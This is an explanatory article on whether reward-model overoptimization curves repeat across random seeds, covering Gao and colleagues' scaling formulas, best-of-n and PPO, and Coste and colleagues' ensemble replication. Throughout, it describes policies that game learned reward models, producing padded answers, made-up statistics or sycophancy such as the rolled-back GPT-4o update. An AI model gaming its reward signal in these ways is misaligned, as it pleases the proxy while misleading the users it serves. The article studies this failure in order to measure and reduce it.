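# Run-to-run consistency of reward-model overoptimization curves

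## What an overoptimization curve is and what it means for one to repeat

Reward-model overoptimization is a failure that can occur when developers train a language model to get high scores from a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which responses people would prefer. At first, the true quality of the responses rises with the score, but past some point it falls while the score keeps rising. An overoptimization curve plots true quality on the vertical axis against the amount of optimization on the horizontal axis.

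Much of the later work starts from the curves in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because those curves are smooth, a developer might use them to predict where the peak lies and stop training there. That only works if the curve comes out much the same with another random seed or a newly trained reward model. Whether it does depends partly on what counts as the same curve.

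### Learning a score from comparisons

Most reward models learn from pairs of responses. For Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, paid labellers read a Reddit post and two short summaries of it, then picked the better summary. The researchers took a language model that could already write summaries, added an output layer that produces a single number, and trained the network to give the preferred summary the higher number. The loss for one comparison is

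−log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

where x is the post, r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the two scores amounts to a prediction of 50 per cent that people will choose the first summary. A gap of 1 amounts to 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 to 88 per cent. Only gaps enter the formula, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Gao and colleagues shift it so that the starting model averages zero.

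### Pushing the score up

The policy is the language model being optimized, and the proxy reward is the score it is optimized to increase. The simplest way to raise the proxy reward is best-of-n, which means sampling n responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. This selects among the policy's own responses without training its weights.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm in most of the older experiments, changes the policy itself. The policy writes a batch of responses and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then adjusts the weights so that responses which scored better than expected become more likely and the rest less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go. The adjusted policy writes the next batch, and so on. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the starting policy, so that PPO maximizes

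r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here π(y|x) is the probability of response y under the current policy, π₀(y|x) is its probability under the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty is used because a policy trained only to maximize the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues set β to zero in most of their runs.

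The average of that log ratio, over responses generated by the current policy, is the KL divergence from the starting policy. It is zero when the two policies behave identically and grows as the current policy generates more responses that the starting policy almost never would. It is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Most fitted curves use d, the square root of the KL divergence, as their horizontal axis because KL behaves like a squared distance. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

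For best-of-n, researchers usually compute the divergence from a formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.6 nats for n = 4, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is an upper bound and can be far above the true divergence. If a model can give only two answers, each equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n gets. The formula is accurate when every response is so improbable that the n samples are unlikely to include the same one twice.

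KL is also an imperfect measure of optimization effort because PPO needs a much larger KL than best-of-n for the same gain in reward, and a policy can change in ways that increase KL without affecting reward. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare optimization methods.

### Why the score parts from quality

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, drawn from a fairly narrow range of responses. Some of its errors are noise. Suppose the proxy reward equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Picking responses with high scores then selects for noise as much as for quality. Each extra point of proxy reward adds only half a point of quality on average, but quality still rises. Gao and colleagues show that noise of this kind cannot by itself produce a curve that turns down.

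The curve can turn down only if the relation between score and quality changes during optimization. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may score length itself, and a policy optimized against it will keep lengthening its answers after the extra words stop helping.

Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on post-training, distinguishes overoptimization from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on held-out ones. An overoptimized policy scores well on held-out prompts too, but it has become better at the wrong task. Lambert's example from deployment is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI shipped on April 25, 2025, and rolled back three days later. One of its reward signals came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the resulting model agreed with nearly anything users told it.

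Laboratory cases can look stranger, as in the samples Stiennon and colleagues published from a policy they had pushed to a KL divergence of about 250 nats. For a post that a person had summarized as a wish to learn gymnastics, the policy wrote "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". It used the same misspelled stock phrases for posts about landlords and roommates.

### A reward model in place of human raters

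Locating the peak of a curve takes many judgements because neighbouring policies differ only slightly, and fitting a formula requires measurements at many points for every reward model studied. Collecting that many human labels is too expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the labellers with a large reward model and defined its score, the gold reward, as the truth. The large model labels pairs of responses, smaller reward models train on those labels, and the policy is optimized against one of the smaller models. Each response can then be scored by both the large model and that smaller model.

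Using a gold model in place of human judgment has remained the standard design. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and leaves tests with human preferences to future work. A curve of gold reward shows how a small model's imitation of a large one breaks down as optimization increases. It doesn't measure the large model's own errors, which separate its labels from what people want.

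### What can differ between runs

Suppose two laboratories follow the same recipe and get different curves. Chance enters at five places:

- Prompts. Any set of prompts is a sample from all those that users might type.
- Sampled responses. A language model draws its words at random, so the same prompt yields different responses.
- The policy seed. It sets the random choices in optimizing the policy, such as the order of the prompts and the responses the policy tries out on the way.
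- The reward-model seed. It sets the random choices in fine-tuning the reward model, such as the initial values of the new output layer and the order of the comparisons.
- The pretraining seed. It sets the random choices in pretraining the network beneath the reward model, before that network has met a single comparison.

Random variation in the test prompts and responses is measurement error, which researchers can reduce by scoring more of them. This error is large for any single prompt. Gao and colleagues print the best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the selected answer is "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, it is an answer about a tornado, with a gold reward of −0.34, and at n = 30,000 it is an answer about a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55. The proxy reward never falls as n increases. The smooth curve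 appears only after averaging over many questions.

Adding a million test prompts would make the curve for one policy very precise but give no information about the policy that another seed would have produced. Experiments also differ in which seeds they vary. When Aouad and colleagues compare clean preference labels with noisy ones, they keep the reward model's initialization, the order of the comparisons and the test responses the same. This isolates the effect of the noise well but doesn't show how much a new seed would change the results.

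### Three grades of repetition

The weakest claim is that the curve's shape repeats, meaning that gold reward rises, peaks and then declines in every run, even if the peak comes at d = 6 in one run and d = 9 in another. Checking this requires gold scores from before and after the peak in each run.

A stronger claim is that the fitted coefficients repeat. Gao and colleagues fit two coefficients to each curve, one for the early gain and one for the later loss. If separate runs give nearly the same coefficients, a developer can forecast the height and position of the next run's peak.

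The remaining claim is that policies past the peak exploit the reward model in the same way from run to run. A curve can't establish this, because each point is an average over all prompts and all kinds of fault. Checking it requires reading the responses or testing for particular behaviours.

An overoptimization curve can repeat even when the behavior behind it does not. In a hypothetical example, two runs start from the same policy and use reward models that differ only in their seed. In both, gold reward rises from 0 to 0.8 at d = 6 and falls to 0.3 at d = 12. By then, run A's answers have tripled in length and become repetitive, while run B's are no longer than before but full of made-up statistics. A length penalty would help with run A but not run B, even though their curves are the same.

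In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained the same small Qwen policy separately against two equally accurate reward models, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama. They report a capture index, the share of the gain in proxy reward that is not matched by a gain in gold reward. By the end of training, the index was similar for both, at 0.41 with the Qwen reward model and 0.43 with the Llama one, but the policies behaved differently. When asked about studies, laws and towns that do not exist, policies trained against the Qwen reward model made up details in 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent for those trained against the Llama one. The latter had learned to deflect instead, and they also left 67 per cent of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

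This case matches the invented example only loosely. The two reward models came from different pretraining families, which is a much bigger change than a new seed. Gold reward levelled off in these runs and did not clearly fall. The totals were similar at the end of training, but early on, at 4 nats, the capture index was 0.14 in one case and −0.14 in the other. Still, this is a real instance of opposite behaviors producing nearly equal summary numbers.

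### Three ways of drawing the curve

Two published curves can look equally smooth and carry very different evidence about repetition, depending on where their points come from.

The points on an overoptimization curve are often checkpoints, copies of the policy saved during a single training run. Each checkpoint is the previous one plus some small updates, so neighbouring points tend to lie close together. A smooth curve therefore shows that the policy changed gradually during that run. Judging whether the curve repeats requires training again with another seed and comparing the two curves.

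Best-of-n curves usually come from nested subsets of one pool of samples. Drawing fresh responses for every n would be wasteful, so researchers use an estimator from the appendix of *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI paper on question answering. They sample N responses once, rank them by proxy reward, and compute the average result over every possible subset of size n. The response at rank i, counting from the lowest, wins in a fraction C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n) of the subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With a pool of four invented responses the weights are:

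| Rank by proxy reward | Gold reward | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 (highest) | 0.4 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Expected gold reward | | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

In this four-response example, raising the top response's gold reward from 0.4 to 1.0 changes the bottom row to 0.65, 0.88, 0.98 and 1.00, which removes the fall. Changing one response moves every point because every point is calculated using it. Real pools are far larger (Aouad and colleagues draw 8,192 responses for each of 128 prompts), so a single lucky response matters much less. But neighbouring points still share the reward model and nearly all their data, so their errors are correlated, and the curve's smoothness comes largely from how it is calculated.

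The points can also be end points of separate runs. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies with different penalty strengths β and had labellers compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Preference for the policies' summaries rose under light optimization and then fell. Because each policy was trained separately, the points need not fall on a smooth curve. If they do, that is direct evidence that separate runs agree, and this is the only one of the three constructions in which smoothness alone provides such evidence. However, all the policies were trained against the same reward model, so the curve doesn't show what would have happened with a different reward-model seed.

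### How much room exploiting policies take up

Interest in whether overoptimization curves repeat stems from the question of whether exploiting policies fill much or little of the space that training can reach. Each policy is a point in this space, with the network's weights as its coordinates, and training traces a path through it. An exploiting policy is one past the peak, with higher proxy reward and lower gold reward than an earlier policy. If exploiting policies fill much of the reachable space, hard optimization will tend to end at one whatever the seed or algorithm. If they fill little of it, something in the training process must be leading to them, and a different process might avoid them. Repeating curves are compatible with both answers, because training could also reach a small region every time.

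## The 2022 scaling-law study

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI circulated their study in 2022 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2023. They optimized policies against reward models of many sizes and found that two short formulas describe how gold reward changes with distance from the starting policy. The formulas' coefficients change smoothly as the reward model gets larger. These results suggest that overoptimization is predictable, but the study contains very little direct evidence about how much the curves vary between random seeds.

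### Models and labels

All the networks in the study belong to the GPT-3 family. The policies had 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters, and each began with supervised training on human-written answers to varied instructions. The gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system. The proxy reward models ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

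Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold-model score in each pair as preferred, even when the gap was tiny. They had also tried sampling the labels at random, which gave noisier results. They produced 100,000 comparisons and held out 10 per cent to measure each reward model's validation loss, meaning its average prediction error on comparisons it wasn't trained on. They rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gold reward of 1.5 means one and a half standard deviations above the starting policy's average.

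In the published version, Gao and colleagues add that this design can give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate is probably worse when the proxy is closer in size to the gold model. A plausible reason is that a 3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6-billion-parameter gold model with the same architecture make some of the same mistakes, and gold reward doesn't fall when both models overrate the same bad answer.

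### Two formulas and their peaks

For best-of-n, the fitted formula is

R = d(α − βd)

and for PPO it is

R = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy and d is the square root of the KL divergence. In both, α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly further optimization erodes it. The two methods have separate values of α and β.

For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd. It is zero at the peak, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the gain is back to zero.

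For PPO, the slope is α − β − β log d, which is zero at the peak, d = exp(α/β − 1). The bracket in the formula equals β there, so the peak's height is β exp(α/β − 1). The gain falls back to zero at d = exp(α/β), about 2.7 times the value of d at the peak.

In both versions of the study, the caption of one graph gives α/2β as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but that expression is the position of the peak, not its height.

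The ratio α/β appears in an exponent, so small changes in the coefficients can move the PPO peak a long way. In an invented example, two runs share α = 0.6, and β is 10 per cent higher in the second.

| | β = 0.20 | β = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward at 4 nats | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Distance d at the peak | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 55 nats | 32 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.48 | 1.24 |

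The two runs are hard to tell apart at a KL divergence of 4 nats, but the second peaks at just over half the KL divergence of the first. For best-of-n sampling, the same 10 per cent increase in β would lower the KL divergence at the peak by only 17 per cent.

Missing the peak by these distances lowers the gold reward only slightly, because the curve is flat near the top. If a developer stopped the second run at 55 nats, where the first run peaked, the gold reward would be 1.18 instead of the 1.24 at the second run's peak. A developer with a badly wrong forecast of the peak's location can therefore still get a policy almost as good as the best one in that run.

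The PPO formula also has only one basic shape. Dividing each distance and gold reward by its value at the peak turns every PPO curve into u(1 − log u), where u is the rescaled distance. The two coefficients only stretch this shape horizontally and vertically. Two runs can fit the formula perfectly even if one peaks at four times the distance of the other, so a good fit to a new run doesn't show that the old stopping point still applies.

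A good fit is also weak evidence that two experiments share a mechanism. *RePO* (2025), which proposes a way to train on preference pairs, applies the PPO formula with different quantities on both axes. The horizontal axis is the average margin by which the policy's implicit reward favours preferred responses, and the vertical axis is the win rate according to GPT-4. The formula still fits well, but a formula with two free coefficients would probably give an acceptable fit to many curves that rise once and fall slowly.

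### How the formulas were chosen and tested

Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by experimenting on all their curves for different reward-model sizes and amounts of data. The PPO formula's slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero, which is a known defect. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but that version extrapolated substantially worse.

The study also tested a power law, d(α − βd^γ), which needs a third coefficient. The best fits had small values of γ. When γ is small, d^γ is close to 1 + γ log d, so the power law gives nearly the same curve as the logarithmic formula, which the study kept.

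The researchers chose the formulas to fit the data, so predicting new data is a more convincing test. They settled on the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000 and only then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, where the formula predicted the results well. OpenAI's 2022 blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law* helps explain the large number of samples. In tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and best-of-n needs about 60,000 samples to get that far.

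The extension from 1,000 to 60,000 samples raises the KL divergence from 5.9 to 10 nats. This increases d, the variable used in the formula, by only 30 per cent, from 2.4 to 3.2.

Gao and colleagues did not test the PPO formula as strictly. In the published version, they state that they chose it after seeing the whole data set. They then fitted its coefficients to the early part of each curve and checked how well the fit predicted the rest. This tests the coefficients but not the choice of formula, since they would not have chosen a formula that failed on the later points.

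### Why a best-of-n curve is smooth in n

Gao and colleagues computed their best-of-n scores with the *WebGPT* estimator, which averages over every subset of size n in one pool of N responses. For any one prompt, this estimate must change gradually with n, whatever the gold rewards are. Picking n + 1 responses at random from the pool and then discarding one at random leaves a random set of n. The discard changes which response is selected only if it removes the one with the highest proxy score, which happens with probability 1/(n + 1). The estimates for n and n + 1 can therefore differ by at most 1/(n + 1) of the gap between the highest and lowest gold rewards in the pool. At n = 1,000 that is about 0.1% of the gap, so even random gold rewards would give a smooth curve there.

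An infinitely large pool would not change this. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n returns a given response with probability Fⁿ − F₋ⁿ, where F is the probability that a fresh sample scores no higher than that response and F₋ is the probability that it scores lower. Both terms vary smoothly with n, so the average gold reward, which is a weighted sum of such terms, does too.

The construction guarantees much less smoothness over long ranges of n. The best of 60,000 responses has only a 1 in 60 chance of being among the first 1,000 drawn, so nearly all the winners at n = 60,000 come from later samples. Their gold rewards could have been much higher or lower than the formula predicted, which makes the advance prediction evidence for the formula, unlike the smoothness between neighbouring points. But the prediction extended existing curves to larger n and didn't test whether retrained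 reward models would give the same curves.

As n approaches the pool size N, such a curve also depends on fewer responses per prompt. The top-ranked response has a weight of n/N, so when n is half of N, it supplies half of the estimate for its prompt, and in a large pool the top three supply about seven-eighths. When n equals N, the estimate for each prompt is the gold reward of the top-ranked response alone. The curve is much noisier there than in the middle, although it looks just as smooth.

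### Larger reward models and larger policies

In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the size of the reward model while holding the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. For best-of-n, they found that both coefficients changed smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For PPO, they could use the same α for all sizes and vary only β. In both methods, β fell as the reward model grew. With α fixed, a lower β makes the PPO peak higher and moves it to a larger KL distance. They used these trends to predict the maximum gold score for each size of reward model.

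The smooth trends are indirect evidence about the effect of random seeds. Each size of reward model had its own training run, with different random choices, and started from a separately pretrained network. If chance changed the coefficients a lot, the points would scatter around the trend. They don't scatter much, so chance probably has a small effect compared with a thousandfold change in size.

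The scatter could still be too large for a useful forecast. In the invented example above, a 10 per cent change in β moved the PPO peak from 55 to 32 nats, and a 10 per cent error might be hard to see on a graph covering such a wide range of sizes. Any averaging over seeds before plotting would also hide some of the scatter.

Policy size had less effect than Gao and colleagues expected. They had thought a larger policy might exploit the reward model substantially faster. When they optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model, the larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. Repeating the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter reward model gave similar results.

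Gao et al. acknowledge that two policy sizes can't establish a trend. Their finding on policy size also doesn't carry over to every training method. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a strong effect of policy size in methods that train directly on preference pairs.

The results for PPO and best-of-n look fairly similar when plotted against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, so some of the apparent difference between the methods comes from the choice of axis. PPO at first needs a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but it peaks at a higher gold reward than best-of-n.

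### The KL penalty

Gao and colleagues tested several strengths of KL penalty with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, a penalized policy had a higher proxy reward than an unpenalized one but about the same gold reward. The penalty made the policy settle closer to where it started, so its effect on gold reward was like that of stopping early.

In a forum discussion of the study, a commenter pointed out that the penalized and unpenalized policies must differ despite their matching gold-score curves, because their proxy rewards differ at the same KL divergence. One of the study's researchers had no firm explanation, but guessed that a penalized run takes many more steps to reach the same KL divergence and that the extra steps "do something weird".

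The finding also seems to depend on the training settings. In the same discussion, Gao and colleagues said they based it on overlapping curves and trusted it less than the study's other results. The overlap appeared again in other environments, but not with some other hyperparameters. They also warned that different PPO settings might change other trends, since they left most of them at their defaults throughout the study.

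### Irregular results

Proxy reward was harder to model than gold reward, even though the policy is trained to increase it. This matters because a developer without a gold model can see only the proxy reward. For best-of-n, the graph of proxy reward against d looks almost straight but bends slightly, so a straight line fits poorly. When Gao and colleagues fitted the two formulas to proxy reward and extrapolated, the predictions were too low for both methods. Very small reward models and very small data sets also produced occasional outliers.

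Training on more comparisons led to higher gold reward and less overoptimization, but α and β followed less clean trends with the amount of data than with reward-model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing.

Training the reward model repeatedly on the same comparisons did little to lower its validation loss. Pure guessing gives a loss of 0.693. Averaged over reward-model sizes, the loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

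Larger reward models did not get past the 2,000-comparison threshold substantially earlier than small ones. In the 2022 version, Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be an artefact of the set-up. The published version keeps the warning about an artefact but drops the mention of the contradictory findings. This contradiction is the clearest sign in the study that a result may not have repeated, but Gao and colleagues give no details of the other experiments.

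The researchers also trained two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters but excluded them because their accuracy was near chance and their results were off-trend. This is reasonable, since a reward model that has learned almost nothing gives the policy little to exploit. But it means the smooth trends apply only to reward models above some minimum level of competence, which the researchers set after seeing the results.

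Results for individual prompts were also irregular, including those for the riddle about something full of holes that holds water. The formulas describe averages over many prompts, so they can't be used to find the best n for any single prompt.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's validation loss alone predicts how well it withstands optimization. If it does, a small reward model trained on plenty of data and a large one trained on little should perform equally well when their losses match. They compared validation loss with gold reward at n = 1,000 and describe the result as weak evidence that it does.

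Later results make it harder to rely on a single measure of accuracy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied judges that compare two stories and write a verdict. Some reasoned in writing first, and others gave only the answer. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold judge on a fixed set of human-written stories. But policies trained on the answer-only judges' preferences reached higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched settings.

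The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The uncertainty intervals that Raychev and colleagues report don't include variation from independent seeds. Still, the experiment shows that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test set can be a poor guide to the policy it produces.

### What the study reports about seeds

Gao and colleagues mention seeds only once, in the caption of the graph comparing validation loss with gold reward at n = 1,000. Most points on that graph are averages over multiple seeds. These were presumably reward-model seeds, since best-of-n doesn't train the policy. They don't report the number of seeds or how much the results varied between them.

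The main curves show how gold reward changed for a reward model of a given size, but they don't show the spread between seeds, so readers can't tell how much a curve would have moved if the researchers had trained the same reward model again. Nor can they tell how much a new policy seed would have changed the PPO results. The published version repeats the caption without adding to it, and the researchers' replies in the forum discussion don't mention seeds.

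The forum replies do help with a different question, whether policies past the peak go wrong in the same way. When asked whether responses changed in recognizable ways under heavy optimization, Gao and colleagues pointed to the example in the appendix and said they had not done much qualitative analysis. The study therefore measures how much gold reward a policy loses but does not show whether different runs lose it through the same faults.

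One of their own calculations shows why the missing spread matters. Developers can train in rounds, collecting new comparisons and building a new reward model each time. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds. If every round has the same α and β, and the distances simply add up, each round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

which exceeds the gain from a single round by βd log k. With the invented values α = 0.6 and β = 0.20, splitting a distance of 7.4 into four rounds would raise the gain from 1.48 to about 3.5. The predicted benefit grows without limit as the rounds get shorter, because the PPO formula is infinitely steep at the origin, so Gao and colleagues caution that it can hold only up to some number of rounds.

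The calculation also assumes, for simplicity, that each newly trained reward model has the same coefficients as the last. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later studied training in rounds, using eight seeds for most settings.

### What later work has confirmed

The rise and fall of gold reward has appeared in several other set-ups too. Gao and colleagues mention visually similar results in the WebGPT question-answering environment. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports the same general trends with openly available Pythia models and a different gold model, including best-of-n results averaged over five seeds. Aouad and colleagues give a clearer rule for the effect of data size, finding that peak gold reward grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

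The 2022 study used closed models, so outside researchers can't retrain the original reward models with new seeds and compare the fitted coefficients. They can still check whether the same curve shape and trends appear in their own systems.

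## A replication that repeated the seeds

In 2023, Thomas Coste, Usman Anwar, Robert Kirk and David Krueger rebuilt the 2022 experiment from public components for *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. To test whether several reward models together resist overoptimization better than one, they trained the same reward model five times with different seeds. This also gave them a measure of variation that the 2022 study lacks. The policy seed made little difference to their curves, but the reward-model seed could determine whether a curve turned down at all.

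### The same experiment with open models

The policy was the 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of openly released language models. Coste and colleagues also built their reward models from Pythia networks, with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a public framework for simulating human feedback.

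The policy answered each of 46,000 instructions twice, and the gold model marked the better answer. Human labellers typically agree on only 60 to 75 per cent of such comparisons, so the researchers made a second data set in which they flipped a quarter of the labels. They ran PPO for 3,000 steps and best-of-n up to n = 12,500, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs.

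The researchers found the same trends as the 2022 study, except that with clean labels they had difficulty observing any decline in best-of-n within 12,500 samples. They therefore used the noisy labels to compare reward models of different sizes.

They describe the reproduction as qualitative and report no fitted values of α and β. Such values might not have been comparable with the 2022 ones anyway, because for PPO they estimated the KL divergence as half the average squared log ratio. This estimate can't go negative, but it is accurate only while the two policies are close. For example, a log ratio of 10 counts as 10 in the usual average but as 50 in theirs. The replication therefore supports the curve's shape and the direction of the trends, but doesn't show whether the coefficients repeat.

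### Little variation between policy seeds

For their main PPO graphs, Coste and colleagues trained with three policy seeds and plotted the mean and standard deviation. They used a single seed for most of the other PPO graphs "due to the low variance observed".

In a later experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen policy three times against one fixed Qwen reward model, using different seeds. The runs ended with nearly the same values on three measures. Final gold reward was 1.67 standard deviations above their reference level and varied between seeds by only 0.02. The capture index was 0.41 ± 0.01, and the average answer was 424 ± 15 tokens long.

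Both experiments used a KL penalty to limit how far the policy moved from its starting point. For their main graphs, Coste and colleagues chose each method's penalty based on final performance, and in Wang and colleagues' runs gold reward levelled off without a clear fall. The evidence for low variance is therefore strongest for policies that have not gone far past the peak in gold reward. Coste and colleagues' runs without a penalty, which show the clearest overoptimization, have one policy seed each.

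### Reward models that differ only in their seed

The five reward models in each set started from the same pretrained network and used the same comparisons and hyperparameters, so only the reward-model seed differed.

Coste and colleagues plotted a separate best-of-n curve for each of the five 44-million-parameter reward models. Some curves turned downward and others did not. The models' validation losses differed only slightly, and the differences did not predict which models would overoptimize. The model with the highest loss did not overoptimize, while some with lower losses did.

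A likely reason is that validation loss and best-of-n test the reward model on different answers. Validation loss averages over ordinary pairs of answers. At n = 12,500, best-of-n returns only the answer that the reward model scores highest, so the outcome depends on errors at the top of the ranking. Two reward models can agree on nearly every ordinary pair and still rank different answers first.

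This doesn't contradict the weak evidence in the 2022 study that validation loss predicts robustness. Those reward models differed in size and amount of training data, so their losses covered a much wider range. A large gap in loss may predict robustness even if the small gaps between seeds don't.

The finding also has limits, since a curve that hasn't turned down by 8.4 nats might do so later. The validation losses come from reward models trained on clean labels, the condition in which the researchers had trouble seeing any decline in best-of-n. The seed may therefore have affected only whether there was a slight decline or none, which is easier to change than whether there is a steep one.

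If the gold rewards of the selected answers have a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, their average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.03. A decline of a few hundredths could then be due to the choice of prompts.

### How five unlike curves average to a smooth one

Coste and colleagues averaged the five single-model curves for their main graphs. Such an average can fit the 2022 formula perfectly even when some of the individual curves peak and others don't.

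The best-of-n formula, R = d(α − βd), is linear in α and β. If every reward model's curve fits it, the average of the curves at each d does too, with the average α and β. The PPO formula has the same property. In an invented example, five reward models share α = 0.6 and differ in β. The last column is the end of the range that Coste and colleagues could reach.

| Reward model | β | Peak at d | Gold reward at d = 1 | at d = 2 | at d = 2.9 |
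|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 3.75 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 1.07 |
| B | 0.11 | 2.73 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.12 | 2.50 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| D | 0.13 | 2.31 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| E | 0.16 | 1.88 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.12 | 2.50 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Gold reward with A is still rising at the end of the range, while with E it has fallen by almost a third from its peak. The average peaks at 0.75 and then dips very slightly. A standard deviation band would show that the curves spread out, but not that one of them never turned down.

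A developer with one reward model needs to know that model's curve. Going by the average in this example, the developer would stop at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples, but the best choice for E would be about 90. The loss would be small, since gold reward with E is 0.50 at d = 2.5 and 0.56 at its peak. It would be larger if the developer went on to 12,500 samples because a colleague's reward model, trained from the same recipe, had shown no decline.

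### Three ways to combine reward models

If reward models with different seeds make different mistakes, a policy should find it harder to exploit all of them at once. Coste and colleagues tested three ways of turning the scores R₁ to Rₖ of k reward models into one proxy reward:

- Mean optimization uses the average score, (R₁ + … + Rₖ)/k.
- Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score, min(R₁, …, Rₖ).
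- Uncertainty-weighted optimization uses the average score minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the price of disagreement.

In another invented example, five reward models score three answers. The first answer is the best. One model badly overrates the second, and all five overrate the third.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
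| Good | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Overrated by one | 3.0, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Overrated by all | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the good one because a single score of 3.0 outweighs four low ones. The other two objectives reverse that order. All three rank the third answer first.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much error survives averaging. If each of J reward models has an error with variance σ², and the errors have an average correlation ρ, then the error of the mean has variance

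σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Averaging five reward models with uncorrelated errors reduces the error variance to 20 per cent of a single model's. The figure is 60 per cent if the correlation is 0.5 and 92 per cent if it is 0.9. An ensemble therefore helps more when the errors vary more with the seed, and averaging does not remove errors that all its members share.

### What the ensembles changed

In best-of-n with 44-million-parameter reward models, all three objectives ended with higher gold reward than the average single reward model, by about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. Gold reward did not decline under worst-case or uncertainty-weighted optimization up to 12,500 samples. It did decline under mean optimization with noisy labels, as the second answer in the example would suggest.

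Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO, where worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimization reduced it but didn't remove it without a KL penalty. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 removed it with no notable loss of gold reward. With a single reward model and noisy labels, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty of 0.2, which also limited how much the policy improved. In a longer run of 10,000 steps with the 0.01 penalty, the ensembles' gold reward stayed close to its best level.

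These results suggest that part of the decline under a single reward model comes from errors specific to its seed. If all five reward models had overrated the same answers, taking the lowest of their scores would have changed little.

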